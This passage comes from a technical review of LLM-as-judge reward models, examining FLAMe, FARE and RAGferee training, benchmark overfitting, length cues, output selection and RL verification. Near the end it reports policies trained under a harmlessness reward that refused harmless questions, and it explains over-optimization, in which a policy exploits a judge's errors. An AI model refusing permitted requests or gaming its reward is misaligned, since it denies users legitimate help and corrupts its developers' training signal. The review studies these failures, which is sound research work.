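| Mathematics | The same for mathematics, above 99.8% | 30,000 |
| Code | The same for code, above 84% | 30,000 |
| Safety | The same for Safety, above 85% | 30,000 |
| Others | All remaining tasks | 3,000 |

A task in several bundles gets the sum of their weights. For example, a generally helpful task that is also in the Chat Hard and Safety bundles gets a weight of 100,000 + 2 × 30,000 = 160,000. Vu and colleagues instead gave a fixed weight of 200,000 to the two most helpful tasks for each of Chat Hard, code and Safety, where the model was weakest.

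A task's share of the training examples is its weight divided by the total weight of all tasks. Vu and colleagues don't list which tasks fell into which bundle, so this example uses an invented pool. Suppose six tasks have a weight of 200,000 each, ten generally helpful tasks average 130,000, fifteen have 30,000 each and the 71 in the "Others" bundle have 3,000 each, for a total of 3,163,000. In a run of 40,000 examples, the task with a weight of 160,000 would supply about 2,020 and each task in the "Others" bundle about 38.

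The range of weights is no wider than before, because under proportional mixing a task at the cap already got about 65 times as many examples as a task with 1,000 ratings. But a task's weight now depends on how much it helps the target, so a small dataset can get a large weight if it is useful.

The procedure is rough in places. A task can count as generally helpful even if it does harm somewhere, since ratings of +2, +2, +2, 0 and −1 add up to 5. Vu and colleagues set the weights by intuition and did little tuning. They also judged each task separately, so two redundant datasets can both get a high weight, while a dataset that helps only in combination with another would get a low weight.

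Small datasets may also seem less useful than they are. Training for 3,000 steps at 8 examples per step uses 24,000 examples, so a task with 1,000 ratings would have to repeat each one 24 times. The model might then memorize them and do worse on RewardBench, although the same ratings could help in smaller amounts.

### What "25 times less data" leaves out

Vu and colleagues claim that FLAMe-Opt-RM used about 25 times fewer training examples than FLAMe. This holds for the final run, which used 40,000 examples against FLAMe's 960,000. In the abstract of the conference version, they repeat this figure and call the approach efficient.

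But the figure leaves out the search for the weights. Tail-patches on 102 tasks, at 3,000 steps each, take up to 306,000 steps, about ten times the 30,000 that FLAMe needed. Vu and colleagues don't give the batch size for these runs, but the search would process about 2.4 million examples at 8 per step, or 9.8 million at 32. Either way, producing the first FLAMe-Opt-RM took much more training than FLAMe did.

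If a team reused the weights, the savings could still offset the search, because each later run would need 920,000 fewer examples. That would take three runs at the smaller batch size and eleven at the larger one. Vu and colleagues point out that a team has to search only once for each application and could use a smaller model to save computing power, but they did not test whether a smaller model would give the same ratings. It might well rank the datasets differently, since model size changed the effect of training in the FLAN experiments.

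For a team that needs a single judge, FLAMe-RM seems the better choice. It scored 0.8 points higher than FLAMe-Opt-RM with no search and 960,400 training examples, including those used to train FLAMe. A team that already has a judge like FLAMe needs only the last 400. However, someone still had to choose the four datasets, which closely match RewardBench's categories.

FLAMe-Opt-RM provides good evidence that the mixture matters. Vu and colleagues compared it with FLAMe over the first 5,000 steps of training, and FLAMe-Opt-RM's scores on Chat Hard and Safety rose much faster. If FLAMe was using its normal batch of 32, it was behind even though it had seen four times as many examples at each point. By the end of its longer run, FLAMe had overtaken FLAMe-Opt-RM on Safety (88.5 to 86.2) but not on Chat Hard.

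### Did the judge overfit to RewardBench?

Developers normally tune and test a model on different examples. RewardBench has no separate set for tuning, so Vu and colleagues chose FLAMe-Opt-RM's weights using RewardBench scores, then reported the model's score on the same pairs. They acknowledge this and say they wanted to demonstrate the method, not to set a record. They also argue that the model did not overfit, because it did well on their other held-out tasks.

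The table shows those other results.

| Benchmark | Starting model | FLAMe | FLAMe-RM | FLAMe-Opt-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-AggreFact | 54.8 | 81.1 | 80.8 | 80.2 |
| SummFeedback | 13.3 | 48.0 | 53.1 | 52.3 |
| AlpacaFarm | 52.3 | 58.2 | 57.8 | 53.1 |
| RankGen | 58.2 | 62.1 | 65.2 | 69.5 |
| CoPoet | 54.2 | 53.6 | 57.5 | 52.9 |
| ContrSearch | 46.0 | 69.9 | 57.5 | 48.7 |
| HHH | 85.5 | 91.4 | 91.0 | 89.1 |
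| Dipper | 48.3 | 48.3 | 47.8 | 48.3 |
| LitTrans | 62.5 | 67.2 | 67.6 | 69.5 |
| LFQAEval | 70.3 | 74.2 | 72.7 | 69.5 |
| Average of the ten above | 54.5 | 65.4 | 65.1 | 63.3 |
| HelpSteer (in training) | 20.0 | 48.4 | 46.6 | 35.9 |

On average, FLAMe-RM scored almost as well as FLAMe, and FLAMe-Opt-RM kept about four-fifths of FLAMe's gain over the starting model. But FLAMe-Opt-RM did much worse than FLAMe on some benchmarks. On ContrSearch, it got 24 fewer items right than FLAMe and only 3 more than the starting model. On HelpSteer, FLAMe scored well above every proprietary judge in the comparison, while FLAMe-Opt-RM scored 12.5 points lower, slightly below GPT-4. On AlpacaFarm and LFQAEval, FLAMe-Opt-RM did about as well as a model with no judge training.

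On RankGen, by contrast, FLAMe-Opt-RM beat FLAMe by 7.4 points, although the task is nearly the same as ContrSearch's. The scores probably depend on peculiarities of each dataset or vary a lot between training runs, which would also explain FLAMe's own uneven gains on these two benchmarks.

So "robust performance across other held-out tasks" is a generous description, though the judge did remain usable for many purposes. The argument is also flawed, because scores on poems and summaries can show whether a judge has lost other abilities, but not whether it has overfit to RewardBench, meaning that it scores higher there than it would on new pairs of the same kind. Vu and colleagues had found that RewardBench scores correlated only weakly with scores on the other tasks, so they could not use those tasks as a substitute for tuning. The same weak correlation makes those tasks a poor check for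 overfitting.

A better check would be to choose the weights using some of RewardBench's 23 datasets and report the score on the rest. A team could also test such a judge on RewardBench 2, which has new prompts. Choosing the weights on RewardBench probably inflated the score only modestly, because coarse ratings and round weights leave little room to fit individual pairs. But FLAMe-Opt-RM leads FLAMe by only one point, so even modest inflation could explain the whole lead.

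### Length and word cues in RewardBench

A judge can also gain points on RewardBench without judging better, because the better response often differs from the worse one in some superficial way. Vu and colleagues counted how often it was the longer of the two:

| Part of RewardBench | Better response is longer | Score for always picking by length |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 79.1% | 79.1 (longer) |
| Chat Hard | 29.6% | 70.4 (shorter) |
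| Safety | 41.9% | 58.1 (shorter) |
| Mathematics | 6.5% | 93.5 (shorter) |
| Code | 35.7% | 64.3 (shorter) |

The last column is calculated from the percentages, ignoring ties in length. A program that identified each prompt's category and then chose between responses by length alone would score 71.6 overall, 7 points above GPT-3.5-turbo. On Chat Hard, always picking the shorter response would beat FLAMe, which scored 66.2.

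Individual words also help predict which response is preferred. In the Safety pairs, "sorry" appears nearly 23% more often in the preferred responses, since many of them are refusals. In the mathematics pairs, words such as "I", "need" and "find" occur mostly in the rejected solutions, probably because the model that wrote them tended to narrate its work, unlike the reference answers. A judge could therefore do well on the mathematics pairs by recognizing a chatty style, and FLAMe could have learned to do this from its PRM800K training pairs.

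These cues make tail-patching riskier. If training on a dataset raises the RewardBench score, the dataset gets a high weight, whether the model has learned to check proofs or to distrust long answers. The threshold for the mathematics bundle was 99.8%, which allows at most one mistake in 447 pairs. It seems unlikely that a 24-billion-parameter model from 2023 could check competition mathematics that reliably, so a task that passed this threshold may well have taught it the cues.

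Length could also explain the odd pattern in Chat and Chat Hard. The better answer is usually longer in Chat and shorter in Chat Hard, so a judge that moved slightly toward shorter answers would lose points on Chat and gain them on Chat Hard, as both adapted models did. But both showed almost no length preference on the CoBBLEr bias test, where 0 means no preference. FLAMe-RM scored 0.02 and FLAMe-Opt-RM scored 0.00. FLAMe had scored 0.03, so there was little length bias to remove.

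Vu and colleagues could find out why FLAMe-RM improved on Chat Hard from results they already have. In about 135 of the 456 pairs, the better response is the longer one. If FLAMe-RM improved on those pairs as well as on the other 321, it got better at judging whether a response follows the instruction. If it improved only on the 321, it probably just learned to prefer shorter responses.

Vu and colleagues sensibly conclude from the cues that researchers should test autoraters on many benchmarks, not just RewardBench. This also applies to their own headline result for FLAMe-RM.

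### FARE-20B-Code: 15,000 pairs for one subject

A later experiment separates the effect of the large pool from that of the small addition a little better. Xu and colleagues took FARE-20B, already trained on most of their 2.5 million samples, and specialized it for judging code. They drew 15,000 random pairs from AceCoder, a coding dataset, and ran one round of rejection sampling, in which the judge is trained on its own correct judgments. They made three passes over those judgments with 256 examples per step, which is at most 176 steps.

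They measured the consistent accuracy of the result, FARE-20B-Code, on pairs from three coding tasks. Code writing and code repair were fairly easy to judge. The quality of test cases, which programmers use to check whether code works, was much harder to judge. Even gpt-oss-120B scored only 32% on that task, where guessing would be expected to score 25%.

On these test-case pairs, FARE-20B scored 11.67 points higher than gpt-oss-20B, its starting model. Training on the 15,000 coding pairs added another 10.48 points. Xu and colleagues describe the total as a 65% improvement, which is relative to the starting score. The total gain of 22.15 points therefore implies that gpt-oss-20B began at about 34% and FARE-20B-Code ended at about 56%. FARE-20B-Code would still misjudge or change its verdict on more than two pairs in five.

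The 15,000 coding pairs therefore improved performance on this task nearly as much as the whole pool had, with less than 1% of the data. Averaged over the three coding tasks, FARE-20B-Code also beat gpt-oss-120B, a model six times its size. But Xu and colleagues did not train gpt-oss-20B directly on the coding pairs, so it is unclear whether training on the pool first was necessary.

### RAGferee: 4,000 pairs and no pool

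In *RAGferee*, Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary chat models as reward models for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system retrieves documents and a language model answers from them. Instead of pooled human judgments, they used a small set of preference pairs made for this purpose. A good RAG answer sticks to the documents and says when they don't contain the answer, but most preference datasets don't teach models to do either.

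They started from MS MARCO, a large public collection of search queries with passages that help answer them. They selected 50,000 queries, balanced by topic and difficulty, and had models from several open families answer each one from the passages. DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, then labeled every answer for relevance and support from the passages. In a typical pair of answers, the better one is relevant and supported, and the worse one is irrelevant or relies on something the passages don't state.

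About a tenth of the pairs reverse the usual preference for an informative answer. In these pairs, the better response states that the answer isn't in the documents, and the worse one gives an answer anyway. Coman and colleagues made them from queries for which they couldn't find one of the documents needed for the answer. The remaining documents were often on the right topic, which can lead a model to answer when it shouldn't.

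Coman and colleagues trained four models of 7 to 24 billion parameters on 4,000 pairs, using the Bradley-Terry loss, to score each response instead of writing a verdict. They also trained versions that write "A" or "B". They tested the models on ContextualJudgeBench, which has 2,000 pairs of answers and summaries based on documents. The table compares the best model of each kind with some other models.

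| Judge | Parameters | Training pairs | Output | Guessing | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFR-Judge | 70B | 680,000 | Verdict | 25 | 51.4 |
| OpenAI o1, prompted | Not public | None | Verdict | 25 | 55.3 |
| RAGferee (Qwen-2.5) | 14B | 4,000 | Verdict | 25 | 53.9 |
| InternLM-2 | 20B | 2,400,000 | Score | 50 | 57.0 |
| Skywork (Gemma-2) | 27B | 80,000 | Score | 50 | 59.7 |
| RAGferee (Mistral-Small) | 24B | 4,000 | Score | 50 | 75.2 |

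Coman and colleagues summarize the result as outperforming reward models with 70 billion or more parameters, trained on up to 2.4 million samples. This summary conflates two groups of models. The models trained on 2.4 million pairs had only 7 and 20 billion parameters, and the 70-billion-parameter judges were trained on 680,000 pairs or fewer.

The 70-billion-parameter judges were also scored by a harder rule. Because they write verdicts, they had to be right in both response orders. SFR-Judge scored 51.4% under this rule, so it could have been right up to 75.7% of the time in a single order, about the same as the best RAGferee model. The fair comparison is with the RAGferee judge that also writes verdicts. With one-fifth as many parameters, it scored 2.5 points higher than SFR-Judge, though that lead could be due to chance. It scored slightly lower than o1.

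Among models that output scores, the comparison is fair, and RAGferee's 15.5-point lead over Skywork is very large. About three-quarters of that lead comes from two of the benchmark's eight parts. In one, the documents don't contain the answer, and Skywork scored the honest refusal higher in 23.2% of pairs, compared with 81.6% for RAGferee. In the other, which tests the conciseness of answers to questions, Skywork scored 43.5% and RAGferee 76.5%. The two models scored about the same on completeness.

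Skywork scored 23.2% where guessing gives 50%, so it had firmly learned the wrong preference for this task. General preference data usually favors an answer over a refusal, and more of it would only reinforce that preference. A few hundred pairs with the opposite preference were enough to reverse it. This helps explain how 4,000 pairs could beat 2.4 million. The small dataset mostly changed which criterion the judge applied, which takes much less data than learning to recognize quality from scratch.

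In two further experiments, a small number of pairs was enough only when they contained the information needed to judge the answers. With 500 pairs, the RAGferee models did better on average than most of the general reward models, and with 1,000 they passed all of them. But when Coman and colleagues trained on 4,000 pairs without showing the documents or using factual support to choose the better answer, accuracy dropped to between 52.3% and 56.9%, about the level of the general models.

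The specialized models scored between 59.2% and 63.1% on RAG-RewardBench, another test meant for the same purpose, while general reward models scored between 67.3% and 74.1%. Coman and colleagues attribute the poor results to the benchmark, which consists entirely of synthetic data. When they removed the documents from it, the general models lost only about 4 points, so most of its pairs can be judged without the documents.

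That criticism is fair, but it doesn't fully explain the specialized models' poor results. Their scores rose by 3 to 8 points when the documents were removed, so the documents made their judgments worse. The training pairs came from one collection of short search queries, while RAG-RewardBench includes contradictory documents and questions that combine several sources. The models may have learned a rule for using documents that doesn't work on the benchmark. Coman and colleagues also never compared DeepSeek-V3's labels with human judgments, so the reward models may have picked up some of its preferences.

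### Is it the pool or the targeted data?

RAGferee shows that targeted pairs can be enough by themselves when general judges apply the wrong criterion. Coman and colleagues didn't train a judge like FLAMe or FARE on their 4,000 pairs, so we don't know whether starting from a judge trained on pooled data would have helped. Such a judge might have reached the same accuracy with fewer pairs, or kept more of its ability on RAG-RewardBench.

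For FLAMe, the pool clearly did most of the work on RewardBench in the order that Vu and colleagues used. It raised the score by 23.1 points and the last 400 examples by 1.8. But the order matters, since whatever comes first gets the credit for everything that both could have taught. The missing experiment is to give the 400 examples to PaLM-2-24B directly:

| | No targeted examples | 400 targeted examples |
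|---|---|---|
| PaLM-2-24B | 62.9 | Not reported |
| FLAMe | 86.0 | 87.8 |

If the missing score were around 65, the pool would be essential, and the short extra run would work only because the pool had already trained FLAMe to judge. If the score were around 80, most of the 23 points would have come from something simple, such as correcting a habit in the starting model's answers, and a developer interested only in RewardBench could skip nearly all of the pool.

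FLAMe-Opt-RM started from PaLM-2-24B and reached 87.0 on RewardBench with 40,000 examples, so a score that high doesn't require FLAMe's 960,000. But Vu and colleagues could design the mixture those examples came from only because they had 102 tasks to choose from. This suggests that the pool was most useful here as a source of candidate datasets, and that training on all of it in proportion to size was a slow way to use it.

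The training run on 400 examples also needs controls. Vu and colleagues could train FLAMe for 50 more steps on its ordinary mixture, and separately for 50 steps on pairwise data unrelated to RewardBench. If the Chat Hard score rose in both cases, the choice of the four datasets would hardly matter. They could then repeat the original run with several different samples of 400 examples to see whether the gain on Chat Hard and the loss on ContrSearch appear every time. Together, these runs would take less than a tenth of the training that FLAMe-Opt-RM's final run needed.

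A single run training gpt-oss-20B on the same 15,000 coding pairs would show whether the 2.5 million samples helped FARE-20B-Code. If the resulting model scored near 56% on the test-case pairs, the samples would have added nothing to the specialized judge. If it scored near 45%, about where FARE-20B stood before specializing, the judge would have learned different things from the pool and the coding pairs, and a developer would have good reason to use both.

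## Using the autorater's verdicts to select and train outputs

Vu and colleagues tested FLAMe-RM on a benchmark for reward models and used all three FLAMe models to choose among computer programs. They did not use the verdicts to train another model, although that is the main purpose of a reward model. The evidence on training comes from FARE and from the older kind of reward model, which outputs a number.

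### From "A" or "B" to a reward

Selection and training both start with several outputs for the same prompt. In best-of-N selection, the developer generates N outputs and keeps the one the judge ranks highest. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained (the policy) generates the outputs, and an algorithm makes those with higher rewards more likely. The developer therefore needs a ranking or a number, but FLAMe-RM returns only "A" or "B".

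One solution is a round-robin, in which the judge compares every output with every other. For N outputs this takes N(N − 1)/2 comparisons, or 45 for ten outputs. Showing each pair in both orders doubles this to 90, but it cancels out a preference for one position. An output's reward can then be its win rate. With both orders, each of the ten outputs appears in 18 comparisons, so one that wins 12 of them has a win rate of 0.67.

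A knockout tournament needs only nine comparisons for ten outputs. But it identifies only a winner, and one wrong verdict can eliminate the best output in the first round.

A bare verdict also omits the judge's confidence. If the answer is a single token, the developer can use the probabilities of "A" and "B" instead. Suppose the judge gives an output a probability of 0.9 when it comes first and 0.3 when it comes second. The two verdicts conflict, but the average of 0.6 shows a slight preference for that output. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the difference between two scores is log(p / (1 − p)), so 0.6 corresponds to a difference of about 0.41.

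Probabilities are less useful after a written critique, because the critique has usually settled the verdict and the probability is close to 0 or 1. The developer can instead sample several judgments and count the votes. Xu and colleagues tried this on PPE with 32 judgments per pair and gained little for the extra computation. FARE-20B improved by at most 3.3 points on any part of the benchmark, and its accuracy on Python problems fell from 59.3% to 57.3%.

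The judge can also grade each output separately, which takes one call per output. But grades from 1 to 5 often tie, and if eight outputs all get a 4, the policy learns nothing from them. Averaging the possible grades, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one, breaks some ties. For example, probabilities of 10% for a 3, 60% for a 4 and 30% for a 5 give a score of 4.2. FARE-20B's grades correlated with human grades at 0.65 and 0.62 on two sets of chatbot responses, slightly below GPT-4o's 0.69 and 0.65.

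The table compares the costs for ten outputs of 400 tokens each, with another 300 tokens of question and instructions per call.

| Method | Calls | Tokens read | What the developer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 10 | 7,000 | A decimal score for each output |
| Written grades | 10 | 7,000 | A grade for each output, with many ties |
| Knockout | 9 | 9,900 | A winner |
| Round-robin, one order | 45 | 49,500 | A win rate for each output |
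| Round-robin, both orders | 90 | 99,000 | A win rate with little effect from position |

In a full round-robin, the judge processes about 14 times as much text as the scalar reward model normally used in RLHF. If the judge writes a 200-token critique for each comparison, it generates 18,000 tokens, while the scalar model generates none.

Some training methods don't need the conversion. DPO learns from pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, so a developer can use a pairwise verdict directly. Each pair requires one comparison, or two if the developer runs both orders.

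### FLAMe's choice among ten programs

Vu and colleagues tried selection on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems with tests that show whether a program works. Three older models wrote ten programs for each problem, and the FLAMe models ranked them in a round-robin. The table gives the percentage of problems for which the top-ranked program worked. Perfect selection would find a working program whenever at least one of the ten worked.

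| Code model | No selection | FLAMe | FLAMe-RM | FLAMe-Opt-RM | Perfect selection | Share of gap closed by FLAMe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-16B | 21.2 | 31.1 | 29.9 | 29.3 | 46.9 | 39% |
| davinci-002 | 17.6 | 22.6 | 23.2 | 18.3 | 63.4 | 11% |
| InCoder-6B | 14.6 | 22.0 | 21.3 | 16.5 | 29.3 | 50% |

FLAMe closed 39% of the gap for CodeGen, or (31.1 − 21.2) / (46.9 − 21.2). Vu and colleagues highlight this result, but FLAMe closed only 11% of the gap for davinci-002, which had the most room for improvement.

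Working programs were rarer among davinci-002's outputs than among CodeGen's or InCoder's. The scores without selection appear to be averages over all ten programs. If so, on problems with at least one working program, an average of 28% of davinci-002's programs worked, compared with 45% of CodeGen's and 50% of InCoder's. A random choice would then have succeeded at the same rates. On those problems, FLAMe picked a working program 36% of the time for davinci-002, 66% for CodeGen and 75% for InCoder.

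FLAMe got at least 89% of RewardBench's code pairs right, and those pairs cover the same 164 problems in six programming languages. If it had been that accurate on davinci-002's programs, and its mistakes had been independent, a round-robin would usually have put a working program first. But RewardBench pairs a correct program with a deliberately buggy version of it, which may be easier to judge than ten separate attempts by a model. FLAMe may also have preferred one convincing but broken program in every comparison involving it, an error that a round-robin doesn't correct.

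### FARE's choice among ten outputs

Xu and colleagues tested selection with newer generators on JETTS, a benchmark that supplies ten outputs per problem and records which are correct. They used four generators and six sets of mathematics and coding problems. The table shows the smallest and largest generators on the four hardest sets. The "no selection" column gives the score of a single output, written by choosing the generator's most probable token at every step.

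| Problems and generator | No selection | FARE-8B | FARE-20B | Perfect selection | Share of gap closed by FARE-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3.1-8B | 24.7 | 35.7 | 50.8 | 53.5 | 91% |
| MATH, Qwen2.5-72B | 63.0 | 70.2 | 80.0 | 82.8 | 86% |
| CHAMP, Llama-3.1-8B | 29.3 | 34.1 | 44.1 | 60.0 | 48% |
| CHAMP, Qwen2.5-72B | 71.5 | 70.0 | 73.7 | 85.6 | 16% |
| MBPP+, Llama-3.1-8B | 54.5 | 59.8 | 68.8 | 76.5 | 65% |
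| MBPP+, Qwen2.5-72B | 76.2 | 75.4 | 78.3 | 84.7 | 25% |
| BigCodeBench, Llama-3.1-8B | 31.7 | 34.8 | 41.8 | 56.8 | 40% |
| BigCodeBench, Qwen2.5-72B | 46.7 | 47.5 | 49.0 | 60.2 | 18% |

In all 24 combinations of generator and problem set, using FARE-20B to choose among ten outputs gave better results than taking a single output. Using FARE-8B gave worse results than a single output in five of the combinations, all with generators of at least 32 billion parameters.

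FARE-20B came close to perfect selection on MATH, but MATH was also one of its training sources. Xu and colleagues removed training text that overlapped with the tests, so the test problems should be new, but FARE-20B had still trained on similar problems and on answers from some of the same generators, including Llama-3.1-8B. It closed much less of the gap to perfect selection on CHAMP, which also consists of competition mathematics but isn't in FARE's list of training sources.

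A comparison with the starting model, gpt-oss-20B, supports this reading. When both models wrote critiques, FARE-20B's selections scored an average of 13.7 points higher on MATH, but only 2.4 points higher on the other five sets. Training on the pool helped on every set, but it helped most on problems like those in the pool.

FARE-20B's selections scored 0.3 points higher on average when it gave only verdicts, so a developer could skip the critiques and avoid most of the generation compute. Best-of-10 still requires ten outputs for every request, whereas training a policy limits the extra computation to a single run.

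### FARE as a verifier in reinforcement learning

Xu and colleagues also used FARE to train a policy with GRPO, the algorithm used to train the J1 judges. The policy answers questions, FARE judges whether each answer is correct, and GRPO favors answers that score above their group's average.

The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Base, and the questions came from WebInstruct-Verified, a collection in mathematics, chemistry and other fields. Each question has a reference answer, which FARE sees. The policy wrote eight answers per question. An output without a recognizable final answer earned −0.5. A correct answer earned:

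1 − 0.05 × min(10, difference in length from the reference answer)

A correct answer could therefore earn as little as 0.5 if it was much longer or shorter than the reference. This penalty probably also makes the policy less likely to list several possible answers, one of which the verifier might accept.

The usual alternative is string matching, which checks whether an answer's text matches the reference. It can reject "one half" when the reference is "0.5". Suppose four of eight answers are correct, but string matching accepts only one because the others are worded differently. With rewards of 1 and 0, the accepted answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other three correct answers get −0.38, so training makes them less likely. A verifier that accepted all four would give each of them +1.

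The table shows the policy's average score on six tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. Xu and colleagues state the first and last scores, and the others follow from the percentage gains they report.

| Verifier during training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 34.3 |
| String matching | About 39.6 |
| General-Verifier, an earlier trained verifier | About 41.3 |
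| FARE-8B | About 43.1 |
| FARE-20B | 45.2 |

Xu and colleagues report a gain of nearly 11 points over the policy before training. They also report a 14.1% relative gain over training with string matching, which amounts to about 5.6 points. So reinforcement learning with string matching, a crude verifier, would have produced roughly half of the 11-point gain.

The policy also outscored General-Reasoner-7B by 0.1 to 0.5 points on three of the six tests. That model had trained with General-Verifier on over four times as many questions. A more accurate verifier may therefore reduce the amount of training needed, though differences this small could be due to chance.

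A run with gpt-oss-20B as the verifier would show how much of the gain comes from FARE's training. That share might be small, since gpt-oss-20B is almost as accurate as FARE-20B on the harder version of VerifyBench, which tests the same skill.

Checking an answer against a reference is also much easier than judging an essay or advice. FARE-20B does far better on VerifyBench than on JudgeBench, where it has no reference answer. The experiment therefore supports using FARE as a reward on questions with known answers, but a policy trained on open-ended writing would depend on judgments that are wrong far more often.

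The number of calls would rise too. If each batch in this experiment contained 1,024 questions, 120 training steps with eight answers per question took about 983,000 checks. Comparing every pair of those eight answers in both orders would take 56 calls per question, or 6.9 million in total.

### Does a better benchmark score mean a better policy?

The direct way to compare reward models is to train a policy with each one and have people judge the results. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) say in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* that this is prohibitively expensive, so they built PPE as a cheaper substitute. They measured 12 metrics in 12 domains, then ran a full RLHF experiment and collected human votes on the trained policies to find out which metrics best matched the outcome. RewardBench's accuracy figures don't come with such a check.

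*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) treats it as an open question whether a reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of preferences predicts how well a policy trained with it will perform. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that a good policy often doesn't require a perfectly accurate reward model, and recommends evaluating both.

A judge's pairwise accuracy and its best-of-N performance can differ partly because accuracy gives every pair equal weight, while best-of-N depends only on which output the judge ranks first. Suppose one judge always puts the worst of ten outputs first but ranks the other nine correctly. It gets 36 of the 45 pairs right, or 80%, but always selects the worst output. A second judge that always selects the best output but ranks the other nine at random gets only about 27 pairs right, or 60%.

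The FLAMe models show a milder version of this. The last column gives the total number of HumanEval problems solved, out of 492, for the three code models combined.

| Judge | RewardBench overall | RewardBench Reasoning | Problems solved after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAMe | 86.0 | 94.7 | 124 |
| FLAMe-RM | 87.8 | 93.8 | 122 |
| FLAMe-Opt-RM | 87.0 | 92.5 | 105 |

FLAMe has the lowest overall RewardBench score of the three judges, but the outputs it selected solved the most problems. FLAMe-Opt-RM scored a point higher overall, and its selections solved 19 fewer problems. The judges rank in the same order on the Reasoning category, which includes code, as they do in the selection results. With only three judges this could be a coincidence, but it makes sense to choose a judge by its score on the kind of output it will rank.

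Even a benchmark score in the right subject can be a poor guide to how well a judge selects outputs. On RM-Bench, which includes mathematics and code, gpt-oss-20B leads FARE-8B by 10.7 points. In the JETTS tests, gpt-oss-20B also judged code better in eleven of twelve combinations and tied in the other. But on MATH, FARE-8B made better selections for three of the four generators. FARE-8B gave only verdicts while gpt-oss-20B wrote critiques, which may explain some of the difference.

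### Over-optimization

A benchmark uses a fixed set of outputs, but reinforcement learning keeps changing the policy's outputs to increase reward. If the judge overrates some kind of output, the policy will tend to produce more of it. Past some point, the reward can keep rising while real quality falls, which is called over-optimization.

Selection has a mild form of the same problem. Suppose the judge's score is the true quality plus a random error, and that both vary equally from one output to the next. Choosing the top-scoring output of ten is still worthwhile, but that output will appear to be about 2.2 standard deviations of true quality better than average and will really be about 1.1 better, because half of its lead is random error.

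Rare but large errors are more dangerous. Suppose one output in a thousand has a flaw that makes the judge give it the highest possible score, however bad it is. The chance that at least one output has this flaw is 1% among ten outputs and 63% among a thousand. The judge will select a flawed output whenever there is one, so generating more outputs makes the result worse.

Reinforcement learning can turn such a rare output into a common one, since every time it appears, training makes it more likely. Developers usually limit this with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, give the formula for the policy that best balances the reward and the penalty:

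π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y) / β)

Here π_ref is the starting model, r is the reward for output y to prompt x, and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose all outputs earn the same reward except the flawed one, which earns 1 point more. If β is 0.2, the flawed output becomes e^5, or about 148, times as likely relative to the others, and its frequency rises from one in a thousand to about 13%. If β is 0.1, its frequency rises to about 96%. A stronger penalty prevents this, but it also limits the improvements the developer wants.

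The average reward doesn't show whether the policy is improving or getting worse. Win rates within a group always average 0.5, and the average score from a scalar reward model rises either way. The developer therefore needs a separate judge or human raters to check the policy's outputs during training.

### A reward for refusing harmless questions

Lee and colleagues found a case where the reward favored bad outputs. They trained Llama-2-7B to follow a stated balance between objectives, such as 80% harmless and 20% helpful. The rewards came from small scalar models, each trained on one kind of preference. The harmlessness model was trained on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's preference dataset.

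When the prompt put most of the weight on harmlessness, the policies refused harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model gave these refusals high scores, but a different harmlessness model, which Lee and colleagues did not use in training, penalized them. The problem occurred with every training method in the comparison, so the reward is the likely source.

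They don't trace the cause to particular examples in HH-RLHF. One plausible explanation is that the refusal usually wins in comparisons about harmful requests, so a reward model trained only on such comparisons could learn to reward refusals in general. A benchmark of harmful requests would not distinguish this shortcut from good judgment.

Lee and colleagues report that the problem did not arise on BeaverTails, another safety dataset, because its questions really are harmful and refusing them is correct. But their own example from that dataset, a question about which animals a person can hunt for fun, is less clearly harmful. The policy refused to answer when the prompt asked only for harmlessness. When the prompt gave helpfulness equal weight, the policy named some animals and advised checking local laws, which seems a better answer to a question about a legal activity.

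Testing with different reward models also exposed a weakness in Rewards-in-Context, a method that does supervised training on examples labeled with their reward scores. It had trained well under the original reward models, but when the new models scored the same outputs, its results fell far behind those of the reinforcement learning methods. Lee and colleagues conclude that it had fitted the original reward models instead of the objectives those models were meant to measure.

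These findings matter for FLAMe-RM because the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF supplied a quarter of its final 400 training examples. FLAMe and FARE also trained on this data. But the reward model that gave high scores to refusals was a version of GPT-2 trained on a single kind of preference, while FLAMe-RM also learned from helpfulness ratings and can respond to different instructions. Its high score on RewardBench's Safety pairs shows that it doesn't favor every refusal, since in some of those pairs the correct choice is the response that answers a harmless request.

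The risk is greater if a developer uses FLAMe-RM only to judge which response is less harmful and takes that verdict as the reward. A refusal can't give dangerous advice, so it is a safe choice under that criterion even when the question is harmless. Before training a policy, the developer could collect a few hundred ordinary questions, pair a good answer to each with a refusal, and check which one FLAMe-RM rates as less harmful. If the refusals often win, the reward should also include a verdict on helpfulness.
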